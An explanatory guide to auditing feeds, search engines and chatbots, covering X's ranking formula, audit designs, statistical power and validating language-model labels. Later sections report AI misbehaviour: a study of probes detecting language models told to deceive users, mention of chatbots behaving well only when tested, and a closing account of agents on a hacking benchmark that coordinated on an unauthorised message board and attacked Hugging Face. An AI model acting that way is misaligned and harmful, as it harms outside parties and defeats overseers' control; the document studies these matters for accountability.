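# How to audit feeds, search engines and chatbots whose training data, alignment policies and ranking rules are secret

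## What is hidden in a feed, search engine or chatbot, and what outsiders can see

An algorithm audit is a study of whether an automated system in public use behaves harmfully. Bandy (2021) reviewed 62 such studies in *Problematic Machine Behavior* and sorted the harms into discrimination, distortion, exploitation and misjudgement. Typical questions are whether YouTube recommends extremist videos and whether Google's results favour certain news outlets.

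Feeds, search engines and chatbots are mediation systems, which select, order or compose the information a person receives. Their training data, alignment policies and ranking rules are mostly hidden from the public. Training data is the material a model learns from. An alignment policy is the set of training choices, instructions and filters that determine what a chatbot will say, refuse or favour. A ranking rule determines which items a system shows and in what order. Companies treat all three as trade secrets, and they also keep ranking rules private because spammers can exploit a published rule. *Auditing Algorithms* (Sandvig, Hamilton and colleagues, 2014) notes that Reddit opened most of its ranking code but kept one piece closed to stop automated vote manipulation.

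The same paper traces the problem to airline reservations. American Airlines ran a booking system called SABRE, which listed the flights of many carriers. Travel agents tended to pick the first flight on the screen, so American's staff chose display criteria that put its own flights on top. In 1984 the US Civil Aeronautics Board ordered operators of reservation systems to tell anyone who asked which criteria they used and how much weight they gave each.

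### One request through a feed

X publishes part of the code behind its For You feed, so a request there is unusually easy to follow. X (2026), in the notes to its May release, describes these steps:

1. The system fetches the user's recent likes, replies and other engagement, along with the list of accounts the user follows.
2. It gathers candidate posts from two places: recent posts by followed accounts, and posts from the rest of X that resemble what the user has engaged with before.
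3. It drops duplicates, old posts, posts the user has already seen and posts from blocked or muted accounts.
4. A model derived from Grok, X's language model, predicts how likely the user is to like each remaining post, reply to it, repost it, report it, and so on.
5. A weighted sum turns these predictions into one score. The system then lowers the scores of authors who appear repeatedly and adjusts the scores of posts from accounts the user does not follow.
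6. It sorts the posts by score, keeps the top ones and removes any that fail a last check for spam, violence or gore.

The formula in step 5 is short:

score = Σ (weightᵢ × P(actionᵢ))

Here P(actionᵢ) is the predicted probability of one action, such as a reply. Likes and reposts have positive weights, while blocks and reports have negative ones. Changing the weights can reverse the order of a feed. Suppose the model predicts a 10% chance of a like and a 1% chance of a reply for post A, and 4% and 3% for post B. If likes and replies count equally, A scores 0.11 and B scores 0.07, so A comes first. In the documentation that accompanied X's 2023 release, a reply had 27 times the weight of a like. With that weighting, A scores 0.10 + 27 × 0.01 = 0.37 and B scores 0.04 + 27 × 0.03 = 0.85, so B comes first.

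Outsiders usually can't see how large the ranking weights are. In *A Code-Level Audit of X*, Bekavac and Mayer (2026) read the September 2025 version of X's published code, which X has since rewritten. They found 30 ranking weights, all with a default of 0.0. X sets the working values outside the published code.

The training data affects step 4, because the model learned to make its predictions from records of past engagement. The ranking rule covers nearly everything else, including which posts become candidates, what the weights are and which adjustments apply. Alignment policies affect feeds as well as chatbots, because language models now work inside feeds too. In the September 2025 code, Grok could label each post as spam, violent or low quality, and filters could then remove posts based on some of those labels. The release doesn't define "spam" or "low quality", so their meaning depends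 on the training and instructions X gave Grok.

### One request through a chatbot with web search

A chatbot adds steps that a feed does not have. According to OpenAI's help page *Searching the web with ChatGPT*, ChatGPT may start a search on its own when a question calls for current information. It usually rewrites the question before sending it to an outside search provider. In OpenAI's example, a biotech researcher asks for the latest on cancer drugs that target the protein CCR8. ChatGPT might first search for "CCR8 immunotherapy drug development 2025" and then, after reading the results, send a narrower query about a particular compound. It can add the user's approximate location, inferred from their internet address. If the user has switched on memory, it can also add saved facts, so when a vegan in San Francisco asks about nearby restaurants, it may search for vegan ones. ChatGPT then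 writes an answer and links to some of the pages it found.

ChatGPT's search answers depend on at least two ranking rules, because the search provider orders its results and ChatGPT then chooses among them. For business and university customers, the provider may be Microsoft's Bing, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT search for Enterprise and Edu*, so the answer may depend on another company's ranking. OpenAI describes its own ranking only as using "multiple factors" that help users find relevant, reliable information.

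The training data shapes what the model can answer without searching and how it phrases its search queries. When the search feature launched, OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT search* described the model behind it as a version of GPT-4o further trained on synthetic data, some of it drawn from another OpenAI model's outputs. The alignment policy affects whether the model answers at all, which cautions it adds and how it treats a disputed point.

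This makes a one-sided answer hard to diagnose, because the user sees the same answer whatever the cause. If a newspaper never appears among the citations, the rewritten query may have missed it, the search provider may have ranked it low, or the chatbot may have left it out. The newspaper may also have blocked OpenAI's crawler, the program that collects pages for the search index.

### What an outsider can observe, partly observe or only test

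An auditor can directly record the posts a feed shows an account and their order, or the text of a chatbot's answer and the links it cites. *Synthetic Sources?* (2026) uses such records to look for AI-generated material among the web pages that ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity cite.

Records of this kind can already show how much the sources used by different products overlap. Grossman (2026), in *How Generative AI Disrupts Search*, put the same queries to Google's ordinary search, to the AI Overview (the generated summary that accompanies it) and to Gemini, Google's chatbot. Grossman compared their sources using the Jaccard similarity, which divides the number of sources two lists share by the number of different sources in both lists together. The average similarities were below 0.2. For example, two lists of ten that share three sources contain 17 different ones, so their similarity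 is 3/17, or about 0.18.

Recorded outputs are much weaker evidence about causes. Grossman also found that AI Overviews were less likely to draw on websites that block Google's AI crawler. The block may be the reason, but sites that block the crawler may also differ from other sites in ways that affect whether AI Overviews use them. A single striking output is even weaker evidence. Sandvig and colleagues point out that a recommendation shown to one person could have many explanations, and that it becomes a public problem only as part of a pattern. Metaxa, Park and colleagues (2021) add in *Auditing Algorithms* that such content keeps changing, which makes it hard to study later.

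Outsiders can see other matters only in part, through research APIs (interfaces that let researchers' programs request platform data), records that users donate, and whatever the company chooses to publish. A donated viewing history from a feed accurately records what one volunteer received, but it contains nothing about people who did not volunteer. On its help page, OpenAI discloses that location and memory can change a chatbot's search, but not how often they do or how much difference they make.

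Published code has the same half-open character. Bekavac and Mayer grade each component of X's system by how much an outsider can inspect:

- In the most open grade, the code contains both the logic and its settings. The rule that drops posts older than 48 hours is one example.
- Next come components whose logic is public but whose settings X can change outside the code, such as the factor that lowers the score of posts from accounts the user does not follow.
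- For some components the code contains only a call to an outside service. The ranking model belongs here.
- The most opaque components appear by name alone.

Their paper also gives an example of a question that reading the code cannot answer. X sells a blue checkmark by subscription. The 2023 code multiplied the scores of subscribers' posts by 4 for followers and by 2 for everyone else. By September 2025 those explicit boosts no longer ran, but the ranking model still received the author's checkmark status as an input. Whether the checkmark raises a post's score, and by how much, depends on that model, which X has not released.

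To answer questions like this one, an auditor has to change an input and compare the results. On the feed, the auditor could publish similar posts from matched accounts with and without the checkmark, then count how often each post reaches people who follow neither account. On a chatbot, the auditor could ask the same question with memory off and then with a saved fact about the user's politics, and compare the sources. *The DSA's Blind Spot* (2026), an audit of TikTok, describes the general method as inferring a feed's properties from its responses to controlled interactions, because researchers cannot examine the model itself.

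Such a comparison also requires measuring how much answers vary when the query and settings stay the same. Grossman found that AI Overviews were less consistent than the other systems when the same query was run twice. If two runs of a chatbot with the same query and settings share 60% of their sources on average, a 55% overlap between answers with memory on and off would be weak evidence that memory has an effect. A 20% overlap would be hard to attribute to chance if it held across many questions.

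### Levels of access

Auditors describe their position by how far into the system they can reach. The usual terms come from software testing, and Casper, Kolt and colleagues (2024), in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, define them for AI:

- **Black-box access** lets an auditor send inputs and observe outputs, and nothing more. Anyone with a ChatGPT account has it.
- **Grey-box access** adds limited internal information, such as the probabilities a model assigns to possible next words. A shift in those probabilities can expose a leaning that the final text conceals.
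- **White-box access** opens the whole model, including its weights (the numbers it learned in training) and its internal activity as it answers. The auditor can also retrain it, which may bring out capabilities that ordinary questions miss.

Casper and colleagues put documents, source code, training data and the company's own test results in a separate category, "outside-the-box" access, because a person can have these without access to the model, or the reverse. Readers of X's September 2025 code, for example, had much of the code but could not query the ranking model it called. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (Goyal, Cen and Ho, 2026) treats access to the model itself as a scale that runs from its outputs through its probabilities to its deepest internal layers.

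Cen and Alur (2024), in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, consider what an auditor could learn from each part of a system alone. Training data can show that a group hardly appears in it, but developers can build very different models from the same data. A description of the training procedure shows which objectives the company set for the system. Around 2017, for instance, one part of Facebook's ranking gave an emoji reaction five times the weight of a like. The company's data scientists later found that posts that drew the angry emoji were disproportionately likely to contain misinformation, toxicity and low-quality news. The public learned of this from a whistleblower in 2021. Only the finished model provides direct evidence of how the system behaves, and even that does not establish what the developers intended. Researchers disagree about how much access a sound audit needs.

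### Who does the auditing

Access tends to depend on who employs the auditor. Internal auditors work for the company and can, in principle, see everything. Company-paid auditors are outsiders whose contract sets the scope of their work. Independent auditors, such as regulators, academics, journalists and non-profits, take no money from the company they examine and often have no more access than an ordinary user.

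The names for types of audit can mislead. Cen and Alur call audits that the company pays for "external" and independent ones "third-party". The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) requires very large platforms and search engines to assess the risks they pose to society and to undergo a yearly "independent" audit, but the companies hire the outside firms that carry it out. Srba (2026), in *Beyond the Checkbox*, compared the published reports and found that their methods and technical depth varied widely. *Outsider Oversight* warns that conflicts of interest can compromise audits of algorithms, as they have audits of companies' social and environmental records. As a compromise, some AI companies now discuss having a few outside evaluators work inside the firm, with deep access but less independence.

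### From housing tests to algorithm audits

Independent auditors' main tool is the audit study, which economists at the US Department of Housing and Urban Development developed in the 1970s to detect racial discrimination in housing. In a paired audit study, two testers who match in every relevant way except race approach the same landlord, and the researchers compare how the landlord treats them.

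Human testers always differ in more than one respect, and may behave as they think the researchers expect. Written applications allow tighter control. Penn HCI's teaching slides on AI auditing cite a 2004 study in which Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan answered about 1,300 job advertisements with invented résumés. White-sounding names drew 50% more callbacks than Black-sounding ones. The slides also cite Latanya Sweeney, who applied the same idea to Google in 2013 and found that it was 25% more likely to show advertisements suggesting an arrest record beside Black-sounding names.

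Sandvig and colleagues turned this tradition into a general programme for internet platforms in 2014. They noted one large difference. A housing study estimates how common discrimination is among many landlords, none of whom matters individually. An algorithm audit usually examines one powerful company, which has every reason to resist. They described five designs:

| Method | What the auditor does | What it can show |
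|---|---|---|
| Code audit | Reads the system's code or a plain description of it | Which mechanisms exist and what the system aims for |
| User survey | Asks users what they saw, or collects their records | Which problems users meet, in rough outline |
| Scraping | Sends automated requests and saves the results | What the platform returns for a given query or page |
| Synthetic accounts | Runs programs that imitate users | Whether a change in one trait or habit changes what an account receives |
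| Crowdsourcing | Recruits people to run tests or record their screens | What different kinds of real people receive |

Sandvig and colleagues doubted that code audits would achieve much, since a ranking rule can do harm only in combination with the data it runs on, and engineers do not write illegal discrimination explicitly into code. They thought crowdsourcing was the most promising audit design, partly because scraping and synthetic accounts carried legal risks in the United States.

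Later authors adjusted the list. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Technical methods for regulatory inspection of algorithmic systems in social media platforms* (2021) distinguishes scraping from requesting data through a platform's API, which is easier to automate but returns only the data the company has chosen to offer. Bandy leaves out the survey and adds the "carrier puppet", a synthetic account whose actions affect the live system and may affect real users. Of the 62 studies Bandy reviewed, 25 examined search engines and only 8 examined recommendation systems. Code audits have remained rare. Bekavac and Mayer cite a 2025 review of 176 studies, only one of which inspected source code directly, and that study examined news apps.

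## Turning a suspected harm into a testable claim

Many audits begin with a chance observation, such as a parent noticing that a teenager's video feed has filled up with diet tips and gym transformations. "This feed is bad for teenagers" gives an auditor nothing definite to measure. Panigutti, Fano Yela and colleagues (2025), in *How to investigate algorithmic-driven risks in online platforms and search engines*, sort audits by the purpose each can serve under the DSA:

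- Risk-uncovering studies follow up an unexpected observation. *The Wall Street Journal*, for example, ran automated TikTok accounts after its reporters suspected that the app drew teenagers into harmful material.
- Reverse-engineering studies change inputs to learn what the system responds to. Boeker and Urman compared twin TikTok profiles in 2022 and found that following an account had the strongest influence on later recommendations.
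- Interface design studies examine how features steer users. YouTube puts the comments with the most engagement at the top, which rewards provocation.
- Risk-measuring studies estimate how much the algorithm contributes to a particular harm.

The parent's suspicion calls for a risk-measuring study, which needs a precise claim before anyone collects data.

### Choosing which harm to test

Meßmer and Degeling (2023), in *Auditing Recommender Systems*, a policy brief from the think tank Interface, propose breaking each broad risk into scenarios with five parts. For the parent's suspicion, the parts might be:

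- Affected party: an individual user.
- Characteristics: 16 years old, with no history of searching for diets.
- Harm: repeated exposure to videos that present thinness or muscularity as an ideal.
- Platform involvement: the recommender system behind the main feed.
- Wider impact: more body dissatisfaction among teenagers.

An audit of the feed can test teenagers' exposure, but as Meßmer and Degeling point out, it takes psychological research to find out whether that exposure makes them unhappier.

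One platform can generate dozens of scenarios, so the auditor has to rank them. A common method multiplies three estimates:

score = people exposed × probability of harm × severity

The choice of severity scale can decide which scenario ranks higher. Suppose the body-image scenario exposes 1,000,000 teenagers, harms 1% of them and has a severity of 2 out of 5. Its score is the product of these numbers, 20,000. A second scenario, in which the feed promotes a poisonous fake remedy, exposes 50,000 people, harms 0.1% of them and has a severity of 5, so it scores 250. But if the auditor decides that a fatal poisoning is 500 times as bad as body dissatisfaction and raises its severity to 1,000, the second scenario scores 50,000 and ranks first.

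Meßmer and Degeling reject this calculation, arguing that nobody can objectively determine the probability of such harms and that putting a number on a person's lost self-esteem is subjective and close to cynical. Instead, they sort scenarios into "high" and "normal" priority by how many people are affected, whether the harm is irreversible, whether a remedy exists and what the platform already does about it. Poisoning by a fake medicine gets high priority even if it is rare. Unless the platform specialises in something like fashion, advertisements that make users insecure about their bodies get normal priority, because other media carry the same stereotypes. By that reasoning, a feed that singles out 16-year-olds for such material would deserve higher priority than the advertisements, since a magazine prints the same pages for every reader.

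More detailed scoring still requires judgement. Sekwenz, Winkler and colleagues (2026), in *Click, Branch, Audit*, built a decision tree that rates each interference with a fundamental right by severity, scope, duration and reversibility, and then rates its effects on well-being and finances. They had a language model apply it to a case about an AI image editor from the viewpoints of different institutions. For the right to non-discrimination, the simulated platform compliance team rated the interference 2, the simulated European Commission 3, the simulated academic researcher 4 and the simulated campaign group 5. The compliance team also rated financial loss higher than the regulator and the auditor did, apparently because it counted the platform's losses rather than the users'. These simulations can't show how real institutions would score the case, but they do show that the form leaves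 room for disagreement. The toolkit also records the strength of the evidence separately from the severity of the risk, so that a severe risk with thin evidence is not mistaken for an established one.

### Fixing the terms of the claim

An estimand is the exact quantity an audit sets out to measure. In the example, it is the share of body-image videos shown to accounts declared as 16, minus the share shown to accounts declared as 30. To pin it down, the auditor has to settle five things:

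| Element | Choice in the example | Problem if left open |
|---|---|---|
| Population | Videos the main feed recommends in Germany to new accounts that scroll but never search, like or follow | Accounts that search may get very different videos |
| Outcome | Share of videos that present thinness, weight loss or muscularity as an ideal | The auditor can widen or narrow the definition after seeing the results |
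| Comparison | Accounts declared as 16 and as 30, otherwise identical | Another difference, such as language, may explain the gap |
| Period | 1 to 28 February, with both groups running at the same hours | New Year diet videos may inflate one group's share |
| Threshold | Any gap above zero | Nobody knows in advance which result would count as a problem |

"Does TikTok protect minors?" is too loose a question to have one answer, because audit results depend on which accounts are studied and what is compared. Saffari and Pierri (2026), in *Auditing Exposure to Harmful Content on TikTok using Multimodal Language Models*, ran accounts with declared ages of 13, 16, 19 and 40 in France, Italy and Sweden. When the Swedish accounts only scrolled, the estimated share of harmful videos rose from 24% at age 13 to 38% at 19, while in France it stayed near 23% at every age. When the accounts searched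 for harm-related keywords, the share in the results reached 35–56% and the age differences in France and Sweden flattened. Xue, Corso and colleagues (2025), in *Towards an Automated Framework to Audit Youth Safety on TikTok*, found minimal differences between youth and adult accounts. *Protecting Young Users on Social Media* (2025) compared ages 13 and 18 and, as Saffari and Pierri summarise it, found more harmful content on the younger accounts.

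The law does not set the threshold. According to *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk* (2025), the DSA lists categories of systemic risk without giving a single definition of the term. An auditor who would consider a gap of one percentage point trivial should therefore say so at the start and explain why.

### How the outcome measure can reverse a finding

Suppose a time limit stops the 16-year-old's feed after 100 videos, four of them about body image, while the 30-year-old's account is shown 300, including six about body image. The younger account has the higher share, 4% against 2%, but the older account was shown more such videos. The share better measures what the feed selects, and the count better measures how much a person receives.

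*When Exposure Is Not Attention* (2026), a paper on news recommenders, distinguishes between what users prefer, what the system shows them and what they consume. According to the paper, auditors should state which of these each claim compares and what denominator it uses. For instance, an auditor cannot tell from a log of recommended videos whether a teenager watched them.

The choice of measure can change which side a platform appears to favour. Ibrahim and Girmay (2026), in *Auditing Differential Visibility of Political Content on TikTok*, describe an earlier analysis in which pro-Palestinian videos had nearly five times the mean views of the opposing side's videos but a lower median. A few hugely popular videos can produce that pattern. In their own data, they found no significant difference in views per follower between opposing political sides, but anti-Trump and pro-Palestinian videos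 drew more reactions per view than videos from the opposing sides. An auditor who measured only reactions might conclude that TikTok favoured those videos, although reactions also depend on how enthusiastic the audience is.

### The audit as a hypothesis test

Cen and Alur treat an audit as a hypothesis test. Let p₁₆ and p₃₀ be the two shares of body-image videos, and let η be the largest gap the auditor is prepared to tolerate. Adapted from their example on fairness between groups, the test is:

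g = |p₁₆ − p₃₀| − η

The feed complies if g is zero or less. The null hypothesis is that the feed complies, and it stands unless the evidence is strong enough to reject it. Like a legal presumption of innocence, this puts the burden of proof on the auditor. Cen and Alur note that a regulator could reverse the presumption and require the company to prove that the gap is within the tolerance.

Whether the law presumes a tool is fair or biased affects how much data a company will want to share. New York City's Local Law 144 requires yearly bias audits of automated hiring tools, and its rules call for enough historical data to be "statistically significant" without specifying the null hypothesis. If the law presumes that a tool is fair, an employer gains by handing over as little data as possible. A test also can't confirm its own null hypothesis with statistical significance, so an audit of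 a fair tool might never meet the requirement.

An audit can report a gap where none exists (a false positive), exposing the company to reputational damage, legal risk and needless changes, or it can miss a real gap (a false negative), leaving the teenagers exposed to harm. Auditors commonly accept a 5% chance of a false positive and aim for 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting a gap of the size they planned for. Those settings favour the company, because auditors would miss a real gap of that size 20% of the time but wrongly accuse a compliant feed only 5% of the time.

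The error rates also determine how much data the audit needs. Suppose the auditor sets η at zero and wants to tell 4% from 2%. An impression is one video shown once to one account, and the number of impressions per group is:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁₆(1 − p₁₆) + p₃₀(1 − p₃₀)] / (p₁₆ − p₃₀)²

The value 1.96 corresponds to 5% false positives, counting gaps in either direction, and 0.84 to 80% power. With the two shares put in:

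n = 7.84 × (0.0384 + 0.0196) / 0.0004 ≈ 1,140

With 1,140 impressions per group, a typical result would be 46 body-image videos for the younger accounts and 23 for the older ones. The 95% confidence interval for the gap would run from about 0.6 to 3.4 percentage points. That supports the claim that a gap exists, but not the claim that it exceeds one point. Stricter demands raise the cost quickly:

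| Requirement | Impressions per group |
|---|---|
| 4% against 2%, 5% false positives, 80% power | 1,140 |
| The same, with 1% false positives | 1,690 |
| The same as the first row, with 95% power | 1,880 |
| 3% against 2%, 5% false positives, 80% power | 3,820 |
| 4% against 2%, with the whole 95% interval above one point | 4,550 |

With only 200 impressions per group, the power to tell 4% from 2% falls to about 22%. Finding no significant difference would then be very weak evidence that the feed's rates are the same for both groups.

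The formula assumes independent impressions, but videos shown to the same account are not independent, so a real audit needs more impressions than the formula gives. Ibrahim and Girmay had 556,946 hourly observations from 67 accounts. When they treated every observation as independent, the gap in views between political sides had a p-value below 10⁻¹⁴⁰, so chance alone would almost never produce a gap that large. The gap disappeared when they reduced the data to one value per account.

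### Checking the labels

The calculation also assumes that every label is correct. Auditors often use a language model to decide which videos count, because human labelling is slow. Saffari and Pierri's labellers each spent about five days, in self-paced sessions, on 100 videos. Their model labelled a sample of about 6,000 for roughly $50.

Suppose a classifier catches 80% of body-image videos and wrongly flags 3% of all others. If body-image videos make up 4% of one group's impressions and 2% of another's, the classifier will flag 6.1% and 4.5%. The measured gap shrinks from 2 percentage points to about 1.5, so the audit needs about 3,320 impressions per group instead of 1,140.

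Errors that differ between the groups are more dangerous. If both true shares are 2%, but the classifier wrongly flags 3% of the other videos in the younger feed and 1% in the older one, there will be a false gap of about 2 points in the results. This could happen if teenagers' feeds contained more dance videos and the classifier mislabelled them as fitness content. Missed videos can reverse a real gap. For example, the true shares might be 4% in the younger feed and 2% in the older one. If the classifier catches 40% of the body-image videos in the younger feed and 90% in the older one, with no false flags, the measured shares will be 1.6% and 1.8%.

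Labelling errors can distort an estimate even when overall accuracy is high. *Benchmark Illusion* (2026) simulated a drug trial in which the true effect was 1.0. A labeller with random errors produced an estimate of 0.62. Two labellers with higher overall accuracy, but with errors concentrated in one arm of the trial, produced estimates of 0.37 and 1.43. *A Methodological Guide on Using Large Language Models for Reproducible Text Annotation* (2026) also warns that inferences can be wrong even when accuracy and agreement between labellers are high.

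Saffari and Pierri show the problem in a real audit. They tested four models against 300 videos that native speakers had labelled, and measured agreement with Cohen's kappa:

κ = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. It is more informative than accuracy for rare content. If 3% of videos are about body image, a classifier that never flags anything is 97% accurate but has a kappa of 0. The best set-up, which gave Gemini 2.5 Flash eight still frames plus the caption and transcript, reached a kappa of 0.42. Harm rates were 3–12 points higher when the same model received the full video instead. Correcting the rates for label errors did not change the order of the countries at the three younger ages, but at age 40 it moved France ahead of Italy, at about 49% against 38%.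 The model's main category of harm matched the human labellers' choice only 29% of the time, so a claim about one category, such as body image, needs its own validation.

*The DSA's Blind Spot* argues that the differences it found between minors' and adults' accounts were too large for false positives in its automatic labelling to explain. That argument is reasonable for a very large gap, but it would not work for a gap of two points.

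For the body-image audit, validation could go as follows:

1. Write a definition with borderline cases, such as a marathon runner's training diary.
2. Draw videos for human labelling separately from each age group. A random 300 would contain only about nine body-image videos at a 3% rate, so include extra videos that the classifier flagged, and adjust for this when calculating the error rates.
3. Have at least two people label each video without knowing which account received it, and settle their disagreements.
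4. Calculate, for each age group, precision (the share of flagged videos that are truly about body image) and recall (the share of true cases that the classifier catches).
5. Multiply each flagged share by precision and divide by recall to estimate the true share. Report both figures, with the added uncertainty from the validation sample.

In the first classifier example above, precision in the younger group is about 53% and recall is 80%, so the flagged share of 6.1% corrects to 6.1 × 0.53 / 0.80, or about 4%. *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) gives another test of whether a model can replace human labellers. It compares the model with each labeller in turn and counts how many the model beats, after allowing for the model's lower cost.

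Human labels can also replace the model's labels. In *Large Language Model Hacking*, Baumann, Röttger and colleagues (2025) repeated 37 labelling tasks from published social science with 18 language models and tested 2,361 hypotheses. Even the strongest models led to wrong conclusions in about 31% of cases. Using 100 human labels alone kept false positives to around 10%, against 30–40% when they mixed human and model labels without correction. Statistical corrections also reduced false positives, but raised the rate of missed effects by as much as 60 percentage points. A hundred labels would be far too few to tell 4% from 2%, so an auditor who relies on people alone has to pay them to label all 2,280 impressions.

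### Registering the plan

Each choice described so far lets the auditor steer the result, deliberately or not, and a steered analysis is almost impossible to tell from an honest one afterwards. Baumann and colleagues found that by choosing among their models and a few reworded prompts, a researcher could produce a false positive for 94.4% of the hypotheses with no true effect. Where a true difference existed, the researcher could get a significant result in the opposite direction in 68.3% of cases.

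Testing many outcomes makes false positives more likely. Ibrahim and Girmay examined three outcomes for each of three topics, for a total of nine tests. If no effects existed and the tests were independent, the chance of at least one false positive at the 5% level would be 1 − 0.95⁹, or 37%. They therefore corrected for the number of tests. Their list of accepted defences includes registering the plan in advance and reporting every combination tested.

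For the body-image audit, the registered plan would contain the five elements of the claim, the sample size, the definition of body-image content, the exact model version and prompt, the validation procedure and the main statistical test. It would also say what happens if TikTok or another platform changes its feed during the audit. An auditor worried that the company might react to a public plan can deposit it with a registry under embargo, which proves the date without revealing the contents. A small pilot can supply the expected shares of 4% and 2%, but its data should not be used in the final test. Cen and Alur warn that reusing data across audits invalidates the basic statistical guarantees.

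## Getting enough access, and what the law allows

An auditor can use synthetic accounts to collect the impressions that the body-image audit needs. But the auditor couldn't learn from those impressions whether the company's staff already knew of the gap, or which ranking weight caused it. How much access an audit needs depends on what the auditor claims, and researchers disagree about the minimum.

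### The dispute over black-box access

Cen and Alur argue that every auditor should have at least black-box access, which means being able to query a system and see its outputs. Queries provide direct evidence of the system's behaviour without exposing the company's code or data. The same test works on systems built in different ways, still works after a company retrains its model, and costs little enough to repeat. An auditor can also test situations that have not arisen yet, such as a false rumour on the eve of an election.

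Queries also can't show what the developers intended or whether they followed good practice, which a lawsuit may need to establish. Cen and Alur would fill such gaps case by case, for instance by giving auditors output probabilities. They think many audits don't need access to the whole development process.

Casper and colleagues argue that black-box access is not enough for a rigorous audit, because auditors cannot inspect output probabilities or retrain the model. Goyal and colleagues cite an exercise in which a team with a model's weights and training data found a hidden objective, while a team with only API access did not.

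Much of the disagreement over access arises because some harms show up in ordinary outputs and others don't. A gap in body-image videos does show up, so black-box access is enough to measure it. A chatbot that behaves well only when it detects a test is much harder to audit that way.

Companies resist deeper access mainly because it could expose trade secrets or the personal information in training data and user records. Goyal and colleagues note that even API access has let outsiders infer a model's design, extract its training data, get around its safeguards and copy its abilities into another model. Platforms raised similar objections to the DSA's rules on researcher access, claiming that their data were highly sensitive and that researchers would handle them carelessly (Bruns, 2026, *Making Meaningful Use of the EU's Digital Services Act*, notes on a talk by Katrin Weller of the German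 research institute GESIS). The same platforms regularly sell such data. The privacy objection is therefore weak for public posts that anyone can buy in bulk, but much stronger for viewing histories and private messages.

### Trading access for queries and computing power

Goyal and colleagues tested how far other resources can make up for limited access. They simulated the auditor with a "probe", a small neural network that receives information from the audited model and produces a verdict. They then varied three resources:

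- Model access, from the final output alone, through the raw score or word probabilities behind it, to the model's hidden layers (its intermediate calculations), starting with the layer nearest the output.
- Data, meaning the number of queries.
- Computing capacity, measured by the number of adjustable parameters in the probe.

They trained the probe 64 times at each combination and looked for combinations that performed equally well. If many queries with little access matched few queries with more access, an auditor could trade one resource for the other. They repeated this for three tasks:

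| Task | Models audited | Queries | Measure of success | What helped most |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Estimate a fairness gap | 1,650 small classifiers | 4–100 per estimate | Mean absolute error | Queries and computing capacity |
| Detect manipulated answers | 1,500 small classifiers | 1–1,400 per model | AUROC | Model access |
| Detect lies | 4 language models | 100–3,000 transcripts per model | AUROC | Access to one hidden layer |

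Mean absolute error is the average distance between the probe's estimate and the true value. AUROC is the probability that the probe scores a randomly chosen manipulated answer (or lie) as more suspicious than a randomly chosen honest one. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect.

**Fairness gap.** The probe had to estimate the difference between a classifier's average predictions for two groups. A larger probe reduced the error by 0.02 to 0.10, depending on the number of queries. For probes with at least 10,000 parameters, more queries reduced it by 0.04 to 0.10. More access reduced it by only 0.01 to 0.03. This makes sense because the gap is a property of the outputs and the main difficulty is sampling error. If a classifier approves half of each group, the standard error is 0.10 with 100 queries split evenly between the groups, and 0.025 with 1,600. The body-image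 claim is also about a difference between two averages of a system's outputs, so an auditor with a limited budget should probably spend it on more impressions before seeking access to the model.

In the test of manipulated answers, a dishonest developer returned the model's response to a different input. To make the switch hard to spot, the researchers chose the most similar input that had received the opposite prediction with similar confidence. A probe that saw only the predictions scored about 0.50 however many queries or parameters it had, so neither data nor computing capacity could replace greater access in this test. On average, access to the raw score added 0.08 and the last hidden layer another 0.06. The middle layer added almost nothing, but the first hidden layer, closest to the input, added 0.05. Beyond about 100 queries per model, more data brought little improvement.

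The third task was to detect lies by open models from the Mistral, Gemma, Llama and Qwen families, with 24 to 72 billion parameters. Some had been told to deceive users about whether a statement was true. Access to the hidden layer nearest the output added 0.13 to the probe's AUROC on average, and each layer further back added 0.01 or less. The probe scored 0.90 with 3,000 transcripts and no hidden layers, compared with 0.92 for 100 transcripts and one hidden layer. With 3,000 transcripts and one hidden layer, it scored 0.98. For Mistral, unlike the other families, more transcripts could make up for the missing layers.

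The lie detectors did much worse on kinds of lies they had not seen in training. With full access and the most data, the average AUROC fell from 0.99 to 0.67. Scores for Llama and Mistral were close to chance on one kind of lie, in which a model under pressure chooses a different answer from its usual one. More training data often slightly lowered scores on the unseen kinds, perhaps because the probe learned features specific to the original lies. An auditor with white-box access could therefore have a detector that scores almost perfectly in validation but misses the deception the audit is meant to find.

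Goyal and colleagues conclude that rules for audits should specify access, data and computing capacity together. A company that refuses to open its model to auditors might let them run more queries instead. That would be an adequate substitute in a fairness audit, but a poor one if the auditor suspects that the answers are manipulated.

The simulations are better evidence for these broad patterns than for any exact exchange rate. None of the three tasks involved a feed or a search engine, and the classifiers in the first two had five input features and three hidden layers and learned from synthetic data. The researchers could train their fairness probe on 1,155 models whose true gaps they knew, which an auditor of TikTok could not do. Their charts show the best of 64 runs, chosen by performance on the test data, which inflates the results. On the other hand, a better method might do more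 with the same resources.

### Deep access with a narrow remit

An auditor can have deep access and still have little say over which questions to investigate. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was running on a hacking benchmark attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Two researchers from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, and one from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI's offices investigating what had happened. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) gives the terms:

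- The parties agreed on seven questions, one of which OpenAI had requested. They covered matters such as which models took part, how the agents reasoned and whether they tried to hide their actions.
- The agreement excluded how training had produced the behaviour, whether it belonged to a broader pattern, how well the safeguards had worked, and whether OpenAI's own investigation and planned fixes were adequate.
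- The investigators could not query the main model involved. OpenAI said it had deactivated and encrypted the model.
- OpenAI could redact any non-public information from the published report. It limited direct quotations from the agents' reasoning to thirty snippets, while the private version contained more than 100.

The access was still far deeper than any outside test could provide. OpenAI shared about 1,300 transcripts and a record of more than 70,000 messages and files. The investigators used these to work out that roughly 1,200 agents had communicated on an unauthorised message board and about 700 had joined the attack. The original plan allowed only two days on site, with about 285 transcripts. OpenAI invited the team back twice and supplied a much fuller set, so the investigators significantly expanded and revised their report.

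More time would have helped with the analysis too. Because many transcripts were very long, the team relied heavily on agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models involved in the attack. The agents made errors, and the investigators could not rule out that some were deceptive.

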